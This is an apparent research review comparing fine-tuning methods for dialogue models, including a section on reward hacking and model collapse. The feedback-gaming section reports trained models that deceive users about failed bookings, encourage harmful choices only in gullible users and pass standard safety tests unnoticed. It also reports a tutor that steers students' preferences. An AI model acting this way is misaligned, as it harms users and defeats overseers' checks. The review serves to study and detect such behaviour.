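Few other studies compare all three methods on dialogue. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), which uses KTO to train agents in a simulated New York, explains why it doesn't use SFT or DPO. In a long social interaction, the harm from a bad choice may appear only many turns later, so many situations have no single correct reply for SFT to imitate. DPO would need a rule for pairing good and bad replies, and the result would partly depend on that rule's quality. These are real obstacles, but filtered SFT needs only a score threshold. Without a comparison to other methods, it is hard to tell whether the gains come from KTO or from repeated training on the agents'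 own conversations, a question the paper raises.

*Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots* (Garg, Sharma and Singla, 2024) is an early comparison of SFT, KTO and IPO from the software company Sprinklr. IPO is a relative of DPO that learns from pairs of replies. The researchers started with 880 invented customer-service conversations, used GPT-4 to work out the rules the agent was following, and paired each good reply with one that broke the rules. In one example, a customer asks about a monthly fee and the bad reply asks for the last four digits of their social security number. This produced 8,457 examples for training and testing versions of Mistral 7B.

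GPT-4 then compared the models' replies in pairs. It could rate both replies as acceptable, which is presumably why the percentages for a pair can add up to more than 100. The table compares two ways of continuing after one round of SFT.

| | Follows the rules | Sounds natural | Avoids invented information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second round of SFT | 69.2% | 50.6% | 94.7% |
| One round of IPO | 74.2% | 64.6% | 91.4% |

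IPO's advantage was largest for naturalness. In Garg and colleagues' table, SFT was better at avoiding invented information by 3.0 to 4.9 percentage points in every comparison, although they describe the difference as around 1%. In another experiment, they used the SFT model's weaker replies as the bad examples. IPO again improved rule-following (from 72.3% to 79.4%) and naturalness (from 58.1% to 76.4%), but the score for avoiding invented information fell from 98.2% to 93.3%.

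They also report that IPO did better than KTO, but this is weak evidence about KTO in general. They used a version of KTO that needs pairs, which gives up its main advantage of working with unpaired data. KTO's learning rate was also only a quarter of IPO's, so it may have learned less. The researchers suggest that KTO might do better with larger batches.

Conversations with real users provide another source of labels. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback such as "Good answer" or a request for a correction in two large collections of chatbot conversations. For KTO, they labelled a reply desirable if the user reacted well and undesirable if the user reacted badly. For SFT, GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to the users' messages, sometimes taking their complaints into account. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and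 Mistral, on each collection.

SFT almost always did better than KTO, which won only one of 24 comparisons across three versions of SFT, two models, two training collections and two tests. On a test of difficult requests from real users, Mistral trained on one collection scored 11.7 with KTO and between 31.8 and 56.2 with SFT. KTO slightly lowered Vicuna's score on the same test.

Much of this difference probably comes from the data rather than the method. The SFT replies came from a stronger model, while KTO had to learn from the replies of the older chatbots in the logs. The feedback was also hard to classify. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators only 55% of the time when it sorted users' messages into positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback. Some users also praised the chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused, and KTO would treat such a reply as a good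 example.

### CollabLLM: rewarding what happens later

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT, PPO and DPO for training assistants that help users work out what they want. In one example from the paper, a user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary Llama model assumed the user wanted the text in lower case with common words removed. The user corrected this later, but the final program was still wrong. The fine-tuned model asked about these choices first and got the program right.

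A judge that looks only at the first reply may prefer the complete but wrong program. Wu and colleagues therefore score a reply by simulating what happens next:

MR(m) = average of R(conversation so far + m + simulated continuation)

Here m is the reply and R scores the resulting conversation. R is a score for achieving the user's goal plus a judge's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Simulating every conversation to the end would take a lot of computation, so the researchers chose to look two turns ahead. This estimates a reply's later effects directly instead of using a value model, but it requires generating extra text.

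All the models started from Llama 3.1 8B. For SFT, the researchers built conversations from the highest-scoring replies, a form of filtered SFT. For offline DPO, they paired better replies with worse ones. They then trained the SFT model further with PPO and the offline DPO model further with online DPO, both on newly generated text.

In the tests, the models worked with a simulated user to write documents and solve programming and maths problems. The first number for each task in the table measures success: similarity to the target document, the share of programs that pass their tests, or the share of correct answers. The second is a judge's rating of how interactive the model was. All the numbers are out of 100.

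| Model | Documents | Programming | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 32.2 / 46.0 | 9.3 / 22.0 | 11.0 / 44.0 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 / 62.0 | 11.0 / 33.7 | 12.5 / 46.0 |
| SFT | 35.2 / 68.0 | 11.7 / 42.0 | 13.5 / 58.0 |
| SFT, then PPO | 38.5 / 78.0 | 14.0 / 40.7 | 13.0 / 52.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 / 82.0 | 12.3 / 46.7 | 15.5 / 50.0 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 36.8 / 92.0 | 13.0 / 52.0 | 16.5 / 60.0 |

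SFT was only slightly more successful than prompting the original model to ask questions. PPO did best on documents and programming but was no better than SFT at maths. Online DPO did best at maths and was the most interactive in all three tasks. PPO and online DPO started from different models, so part of the difference between them may come from earlier training.

Some of the gaps are also small. On the 200-problem maths test, SFT solved 27, PPO 26 and online DPO 33. The difference between PPO and online DPO is only about one standard error. The interactivity ratings differ much more clearly, but asking questions isn't always helpful. In a separate test, the online DPO model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original Llama. On clear questions, the share it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

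Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time, although some complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given. This is stronger evidence than results from simulated users. The study didn't compare the training methods with each other, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer PPO or online DPO.

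Training time may also affect the choice of method. *ATPO* (2026) trained models to hold medical conversations with a simulated user and measured how long different algorithms took to reach comparable performance. PPO took 3.0 hours, while GRPO took 4.9 hours even though it doesn't use a value model. The fastest version of the paper's own method, which explores several continuations of a conversation as branches of a tree, took 2.2 hours.

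### DPO for staying in character

The persona study doesn't include DPO, although a developer can easily create the pairs it needs without having a judge score replies. In *Persona-Consistent Dialogue Generation via Pseudo Preference Tuning*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2025) gave a model the wrong persona, taken at random from another dialogue. They used its reply as the bad example and the reply recorded in the dataset as the good one. For Ethan, the brewery worker from Wisconsin, the bad reply might come from a model told to play a chef from Chicago.

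DPO on these pairs produced more consistent and natural replies than SFT. It also did better than reinforcement learning with a reward based on whether the reply follows from the persona or contradicts it. Reinforcement learning did best in the persona study, but that study used a different algorithm and a much larger judge. Because the good replies in the pairs come from the dataset and the bad ones from the model, DPO may partly learn to tell the two writing styles apart. Using a reply the model wrote when given the correct persona as the good example would avoid this.

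*PersoDPO* (Afzoon, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) collected replies from six models and scored them automatically for coherence, fit with the persona, length and format. It formed about 9,000 pairs of replies and gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference in score. For comparison, it trained the same small Qwen model with ordinary DPO.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|
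| Consistency with the persona | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Closeness to the persona | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Whether the reply follows from the dialogue | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Coherence | 0.98 | 0.70 |

The paper calls the drop in coherence slight, but it is the largest difference in the table. The comparison also gives little evidence about the effect of the weighting. The pairs for ordinary DPO differed only in whether the reply had the required format, so that model could not learn about personas from them. The researchers trained the weighted version using the same four measures they later used to test it. A fairer test would train ordinary DPO on the same 9,000 pairs without the weights.

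### Another meaning of consistency

Researchers also use "consistency training" for a method, unrelated to personas, that trains a model to respond the same way to two versions of a prompt. For example, a model that answers a question correctly should still do so when the user insists on a wrong answer. Giving in is a form of sycophancy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a simple version in which the model answers the clean prompt and SFT then trains it to give that answer to the altered prompt.

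Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replaced the recorded answers with fresh ones, using a form of self-distillation. The student answers the altered prompt x̃, and a frozen teacher assigns a probability to each token of that answer, but with the clean prompt x as its input. Training reduces the average of

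δ_t = log π_θ(y_t | y_<t, x̃) − log π_T(y_t | y_<t, x)

Suppose the user insists that the answer is C. If the student gives C a probability of 0.6 and the teacher, which hasn't seen the user's claim, gives it 0.1, δ is log(0.6/0.1), or about 1.79. Training therefore makes the student less likely to answer C.

Across three models, the share of answers that adopted the user's wrong suggestion was 15.4% before training, 11.2% after SFT and 8.1% after the on-policy method. SFT also did more damage to other abilities. After training to reduce sycophancy, one model lost 15 to 35 percentage points on three general tests with SFT, and at most about 7 with the on-policy method.

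The results for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests, are harder to use because the paper gives conflicting figures. The researchers trained an attacker to find prompts that worked against each model. According to the abstract, the SFT models resisted 87% of the attacks on average, but according to the introduction, the attacker succeeded 87% of the time. The results section puts the attacker's average success rate at 5%, which would mean the SFT models resisted 95%. In all three passages, the on-policy method resisted nearly every attack.

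This study helps to explain PPO's results because it compares recorded and fresh text without a separate judge. It suggests some of PPO's advantage in honesty could come from training on fresh replies. However, the teacher's probabilities for each token also carry more information than a recorded answer does, which is another difference between the two methods. Han and colleagues didn't test DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward, and their prompts were mostly single questions, so the result may not carry over to long conversations.

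### Who compared what

The table adds the persona study and the negotiation study by Jiang and colleagues to the comparisons in this section. "Best" means the highest average, even where the lead could be due to chance.

| Study | Methods | Source of the text | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues, persona study | SFT, KTO, PPO | Three small models playing both sides; fresh lines for PPO | PPO for students and patients; PPO and SFT about equal for chat partners |
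| Abdulhai and colleagues, deception study | SFT, filtered SFT, KTO, REINFORCE, PPO | Models playing seller and buyer; fresh replies for REINFORCE and PPO | PPO for honesty; SFT and filtered SFT for task reward |
| Jiang and colleagues, negotiation | SFT, KTO, PPO | The current model talking to a copy of the original | KTO for quality and speed of deals |
| Wu and colleagues | SFT, PPO, DPO | Llama talking to a simulated user | PPO for documents and programming; online DPO for maths and interactivity |
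| Garg and colleagues | SFT, IPO, KTO | Invented customer-service conversations | IPO for following rules and sounding natural; SFT for avoiding invented information |
| Liu, Zhang and Choi | SFT, KTO | Real users talking to chatbots; GPT-4o-mini rewrote the replies for SFT | SFT in 23 of 24 comparisons |
| Takayama and colleagues | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO | Recorded dialogues, with generated bad replies for DPO | DPO for consistency and naturalness |
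| Afzoon and colleagues | Ordinary and weighted DPO | Replies from six models to recorded dialogues | Weighted DPO on three measures; ordinary DPO for coherence |
| Han and colleagues | SFT, on-policy consistency training | The model's own answers, recorded for SFT and fresh for the on-policy method | On-policy method for resisting sycophancy and keeping other abilities |

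## When the model learns to exploit a simulated partner or judge

The PPO seller misled buyers less because its reward measured what the buyers came to believe. Many rewards instead measure approval, such as a judge's rating or a user's thumbs-up. Training then reinforces any reply that wins approval, whether it helped the user, flattered them or hid a mistake. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the developer wanted. In feedback gaming, the model does this by influencing the person or model that gives the score.

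A dialogue model can learn simple tricks that raise its score from a judge. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained dialogue models on scores from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. The dialogue models began to write very long replies, repeat recent lines word for word and put several alternative replies in brackets. Better filters and a reward based on length stopped some of this but led to new tricks. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use as the judge during training.

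A conversation partner offers more to exploit, because the model can change what the partner wants or believes before the partner gives a score.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used KTO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been safety-trained. In each round, the current model answered simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. KTO then trained the model on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, and the updated model started the next round. Another copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied the ratings in three of the four settings, and GPT-4o-mini supplied them in the advice setting.

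| Setting | What the user brings | What earned a thumbs-up | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful temptation, such as drug use | Support for giving in to it | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, which fails because of an error | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of the trip |
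| Advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. KTO has no special way of searching for high-scoring replies, so it relied on random variation among the model's replies. A reply that was slightly less discouraging than usual could earn a thumbs-up, and the next round started from a model that wrote more such replies. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

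Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, especially the good experiences that follow harmful choices in the advice setting. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. When conversations ran up to 10 exchanges, training became unstable and the models did not become significantly more harmful. The researchers did not test the models on real users, but they cite another 2024 study in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about facts and code.

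### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

In these experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then divided the therapy users into two groups. The descriptions of one group implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others made their own decisions. Only the first group rewarded the model for encouraging harmful plans. Even when this group was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage those plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

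A calculation shows why so few users are enough. Suppose each user gives 1 point to a reply they like and 0 to any other. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98, and one that encourages everyone averages 0.02. A model that encourages only the gullible users and gives the rest sound advice averages 1. Training favours this last model as long as something in the conversation distinguishes the two groups. A developer who watches only the average would see it rise from 0.98 to 1.

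The result also held when Williams and colleagues removed the description of the user as gullible, leaving other differences between the groups as clues.

Some evidence suggests that real users also reward the wrong things. In two collections of real chatbot logs, Liu and colleagues used an automatic detector to measure the toxicity of users' requests, and found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. This makes the assumption of a small group with harmful preferences more plausible, though it doesn't show that 2% of users would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use.

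### What the safety measures missed

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy. Even models trained on users who all rewarded harmful behaviour often scored about the same as the original. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. These tests use general prompts, while this model misbehaved only with users who resembled the vulnerable group. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue.

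They also added ordinary safety examples to every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. But in the therapy and politics settings, models could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather. This strategy is harder to detect than a false confirmation because a remark about the weather is harmless by itself.

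Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with 10% vulnerable users to write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had not included written reasoning.

### The tutor that changed its student's mind

The experiments by Williams and colleagues used models from 2024. Later work has found gaming in other tasks and with other training methods.

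*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a tutor that adapts to its student. The simulated student prefers either stories or hands-on activities, and the tutor has to find out which. After each exchange, a classifier uses the conversation so far to estimate the probability of each preference. The tutor receives one reward based on this estimate and another for the general quality of the lesson.

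Let p be the probability that the classifier assigns to the student's true preference. Wan and colleagues tested several rewards, including these two:

accuracy reward = p − 1/2

certainty reward = p × log p + (1 − p) × log(1 − p) + log 2

Suppose the student prefers stories.

| Classifier's probability for stories | Accuracy reward | Certainty reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
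| 0.05 | −0.45 | 0.49 |

The certainty reward is just as high when the classifier is confidently wrong, so a tutor can earn it by making every student look like a hands-on learner. In one printed lesson, the student asks for a story and the tutor answers, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too". The student then claims to learn best by doing, and the two spend the rest of the lesson on experiments and models.

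Gemini 1.5 Pro compared this tutor with one trained without the extra reward. It judged the certainty-trained tutor better adapted to the student in 96% of comparisons for hands-on learners, but in only 0.5% for students who preferred stories. The average is 48%, which alone would suggest that the two tutors were about equally good. When Gemini judged the general quality of the lessons without considering the student's preference, the certainty-trained tutor beat all the others, so a judge with the wrong criteria can favor a tutor that overrides its students' preferences.

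The accuracy reward removed the incentive to push students towards one preference, but it also taught the tutor to prolong its lessons. Once the classifier had identified the student's preference with 95% confidence, every extra exchange added another 0.45 points. A reward for the change in accuracy gives those points only once. Wan and colleagues found that a tutor trained on changes in log p did not prolong its lessons and won 81% of the quality comparisons with the tutor trained on p.

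In the persona study, Abdulhai and colleagues cite a similar case of an easily persuaded student and call it reward hacking. A student who sticks to stories would make the tutor's strategy less effective. The incentive might remain, though, because the classifier's input also includes the tutor's lines, and it could wrongly count a lesson full of experiments as evidence about the student.

### Winning over customers and voters

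*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people played by gpt-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice, which is a form of filtered SFT. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou prompted the models to remain truthful.

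Both methods generally made the texts more successful with the simulated audience. The table gives the percentage of texts that GPT-4o flagged for harmful content.

| Harmful content | Model | Before training | Filtered SFT | With audience comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
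| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. In one sales pitch, the model invented a silicone case for a watch, and in a post about a bombing it raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

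The abstract presents the results as trade-offs: 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. But the first two pairs combine results from different models. In the sales pair, the 6.3% comes from Llama after filtered SFT, which increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from Llama trained with the second method. In the election pair, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation comes from Qwen.

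The relative increases also make some small changes look large. With 1,024 test articles, a rise of 188.6% means about 49 posts with disinformation instead of 17, which is still a substantial change. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing means about 27 pitches instead of 23. When GPT-4o checked the original Llama's pitches three times, its results ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so this difference could be noise.

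The results also varied with the type of audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by characteristics such as age, income and education. Misrepresentation again rose, by an average of 18.0%, and populism by an average of 19.3%. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches, choosing them over the original Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. Misrepresentation can explain only a little of this advantage. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the pitches for it, and if all of those had won instead of half, they would have added only 1.3 percentage points. Skill at persuading simulated customers can therefore carry over to real ones, but most of that skill was probably ordinary salesmanship.

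### Does the training method change the risk?

Williams and colleagues argue that gaming is caused mainly by flawed feedback, not by a weakness of KTO. If a harmful reply gets a high score, any effective method that learns from scores will make that reply more likely. A method that is better at finding high-scoring replies should make the problem worse. In preliminary experiments, they got similar results with a form of expert iteration.

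Later results support this argument. El and Zou's models became more harmful through filtered SFT, without reinforcement learning. When Wan and colleagues changed the reward but kept the training method, their tutor stopped steering students towards one preference.

The training method can still affect how quickly a model finds a flaw and how far it exploits that flaw. A model trained with plain SFT has no judge to exploit, although it will copy any flattery in the data. With a fixed dataset, filtered SFT and KTO can't reinforce new tricks the way PPO can, but the experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that collecting new conversations each round removes this limit.

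Training settings also matter. *SimHack* (2026) examined reward hacking in programming tasks and found that a low initial rate of hacking did not reliably predict when it would become dominant. The timing also depended on how training went after that. The researchers could partly predict the timing for new combinations of settings, such as a different model size or learning rate, by simulating how hacking spread in earlier runs.

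A direct test would train SFT, KTO and PPO models on the same flawed scores and compare their behaviour at the same reward. Williams and colleagues did not test PPO, and El and Zou leave reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO to future work. It is reasonable to expect a greater risk from PPO, but these studies do not show how much greater.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Even a model that never games its feedback can learn the wrong lesson from an unrealistic user.

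*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily simulated users could be diverted. In one test, the assistant said it didn't know the answer to the user's question and suggested another topic. GPT-4o, playing the user, kept to its original question 71% of the time. In another, the assistant asked the user to answer the user's own multiple-choice question, and GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time. A model talking to a partner like this has many opportunities to steer the conversation towards something easier.

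Naous and colleagues also trained a user simulator, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. It scored 95% and 94% on the same two tests. As an assistant, GPT-4o completed 74.6% of maths and programming tasks when another GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The lower figure may be more realistic, but the study did not test real users on the same tasks. UserLM-8b often added its own demands, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, which may have made some tasks harder.

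In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

The simulated customers were easier to serve than human ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. Simulators also tended to give all the necessary details at once and rarely complained. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

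Simulated ratings were also too generous. After reading the conversations, GPT-5.1 gave the agent an overall score higher than people's by 18% of the scale, and a much higher rating for willingness to use the agent again. However, it rated task completion slightly lower than people did. A developer who trained on these ratings would get little warning when the agent annoyed people.

An automatic check can't simply replace a user's rating. The benchmark's own reward compares the final state of a database with the expected result. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Later audits found errors in the benchmark, which may explain some of the disagreement.

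### Would better simulators help?

One answer to these problems is to build better simulators. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They compared 24 simulators with users in 5,000 real conversations about programming and 5,000 about writing. They grouped the conversations by how users made requests, gave background information and reacted to answers, then measured the divergence in how often each type of behaviour occurred. A divergence of 0 means that simulated and real users showed the same mix of behaviour.

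| User | Divergence, programming | Divergence, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion, a trained simulator | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b, a trained simulator | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.423 | 0.608 |

The two trained simulators, which have only about 8 billion parameters, were closer to real users than the ordinary Llama model of similar size. A mix of simulators with complementary behaviour was closer still. UserLM-8b's result may be too favourable, because its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

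Zhou and colleagues found much less benefit from special training. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on their index and HumanLM-opinion 46.9, while the unspecialised GPT-4o scored 71.2. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The trained simulators probably scored lower because airline and retail tasks require the simulator to follow detailed instructions, which they did poorly. A simulator that is realistic in one setting can therefore be a poor choice in another. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a more realistic customer prompt for GPT-5 mini, its score also fell, from 70.9 to 64.6.

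A more varied simulated user can be harder to exploit. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents with two versions of the same simulated user, one with very predictable wording and one with more random wording. The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards sooner, but it became worse at the actual tasks because it had learned to exploit that user's habits.

Realism alone will not stop feedback gaming, however. Some real users reward flattery or fail to notice a lie, so an accurate simulator has to include them, and a model trained on their approval would still learn to flatter or deceive. Rewarding honesty or the user's later well-being addresses that problem more directly, if the developer can measure either one.

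### Warning signs

A sudden change in the length of messages or conversations is easy to detect. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) rewarded simulated users for sounding natural, as judged by a fixed scoring model. Within 75 training steps, they had maximised the reward by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. The remedy is to retrain the scoring model regularly on the simulator's latest conversations, so that it can learn to recognise new exploits.

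Plotting each part of the reward separately can reveal gaming that doesn't show in the total. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model received one reward for writing critiques similar to human ones and another for reaching the right verdict. Late in training, its critiques became extremely long and repeated the same points. The reward for similarity rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell.

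For dialogue training, these signs are worth checking at regular intervals:

| Warning sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| The reward rises, but other judges see no improvement | Have a stronger model from another family and a few people rate a sample without seeing the reward |
| Messages or conversations become much longer or shorter | Track the length of messages and the number of turns separately |
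| The model repeats phrases, praise or questions | Count repeated word sequences within and between conversations |
| Some users benefit while others lose | Compare scores for each type of persona |
| The advice depends on how easily the user can be influenced | Change only that part of the persona and compare the replies |
| The partner gives up its original wishes | Compare its later statements with its persona |
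| The model claims success after a failure | Compare its claims with the records of the tools it used |

Developers also need to run these checks on situations like those in training. General tests missed the harmful therapy advice because they contained few of the cues that triggered it. Williams and colleagues point out that this puts outside evaluators at a disadvantage, because they usually don't have the training prompts.

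## What generated conversations pass on to the model trained on them

Generated conversations can harm the model trained on them even when nobody games a score. The model can lose unusual ways of answering and pick up habits that no reader would notice in the text.

### How rare replies disappear

Suppose simulated patients hide their grief behind a joke in 1% of their lines. A developer samples 100 lines, trains a new model that reproduces the sample's frequencies exactly, then repeats the process with each new model. The chance that the first batch contains no such jokes is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, neither the new model nor any later one will produce them. A minority opinion or a regional phrase can disappear in the same way.

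| Lines per round | No jokes left after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 53% | 84% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 0.2% | 18% |

The average share of jokes stays at 1%, because a batch may by chance contain three or four. But once the share reaches zero, it stays there, so after enough rounds only one kind of reply remains.

Sampling settings can speed this up. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely text even more likely. If joking were a single yes-or-no choice, a temperature of 0.7 would cut the share of jokes from 1% to 0.14% in one round.

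Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought wide attention to the problem, under the name model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, a model loses rare kinds of text. In late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles, had it continue every passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. Later models predicted the real articles less well. They produced more text that was likely under the first model, along with some errors that the first model would never have made. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the decline was minor. The continuations were generated by searching for likely text, which probably removed some rare phrasing by itself.

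### Does keeping the old data prevent collapse?

In the experiment without original articles, each generation's text replaced the previous generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with adding the new text to all the earlier data, using small language models trained on children's stories. Replacing the data made each generation worse at predicting the original stories, while accumulating it kept the error steady or reduced it. Dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on a purely generated dataset that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly.

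They also analysed a simple linear model in which every generation adds a random error. When each generation's data replaces the old data, the errors add up as 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so the total grows with every generation. When new data is added to the old, the i-th generation's error is weighted by 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. If the dataset grows but contains only generated data, the weights are 1/i, and their sum grows slowly without limit.

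GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this study, so the result supports keeping the first dataset even if a model wrote it. This is useful for therapy, where human transcripts are hard to get. But old data can preserve only the variety it contains, and may not preserve all of it. In an experiment with pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data still produced both men and women but stopped producing details such as glasses.

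Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some researchers use the term for any increase in error and others only for an error that grows without limit, so they can draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study. He and his colleagues argue that a catastrophic decline is unlikely because developers don't delete their real data, but they expect models to lose some rare kinds of text.

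*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that adding generated data to the original data, rather than replacing it, can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but only under certain assumptions. Without them, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical. Researchers now largely agree that replacing all the original data is harmful and that keeping it helps, but not on how much real data a model needs.

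The optimistic argument applies to training on the whole web, where old text remains available. Fine-tuning on generated conversations can be closer to the pessimistic case. In expert iteration, for example, the developer replaces the data by generating a new batch each round and discarding the last one. *Break Step* (2026) tests such a loop with models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continues 4,200 prompts, a quality filter keeps half of the results, and a fresh copy of the original model is trained on that half. The variety of words fell quickly in two StableLM models and more slowly in two Qwen models. These runs used the same random seed in every generation, which may have made the losses worse, so changing the seed each round is sensible.

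### Variety under the three methods

All the evidence above on repeated training comes from models that imitate text, as in SFT. Even one round of SFT can make a model's output less varied. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes this to the model neglecting rare patterns in a small dataset and forgetting some of the varied text it learned from earlier.

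KTO could remove minority replies faster than SFT does, especially if the judge labels them undesirable. This risk is an inference from the proof that an ideal KTO policy always gives the majority's preferred reply.

PPO trains on the policy's own samples, so a reply that the policy stops producing never gets another score. The penalty for diverging from the reference model should slow this loss of variety. Some evidence comes from GRPO, a close relative of PPO. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, observed a marked loss of diversity during training, but their reward closely followed the model's own probabilities and therefore favoured typical text. Abdulhai and colleagues did not measure how varied their fine-tuned models' replies were in the persona study.

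The average loss can hide the problem. If a model's rate of joking falls from 1% of lines to 0.1%, its average loss on the original data rises by only about 0.014 per line. A better check is to generate many replies to the same prompt and measure how much they overlap. *Break Step* uses Self-BLEU, which compares word sequences across texts and rises as they become more alike. *Break Step* also measures how far the average meaning of the texts has moved.

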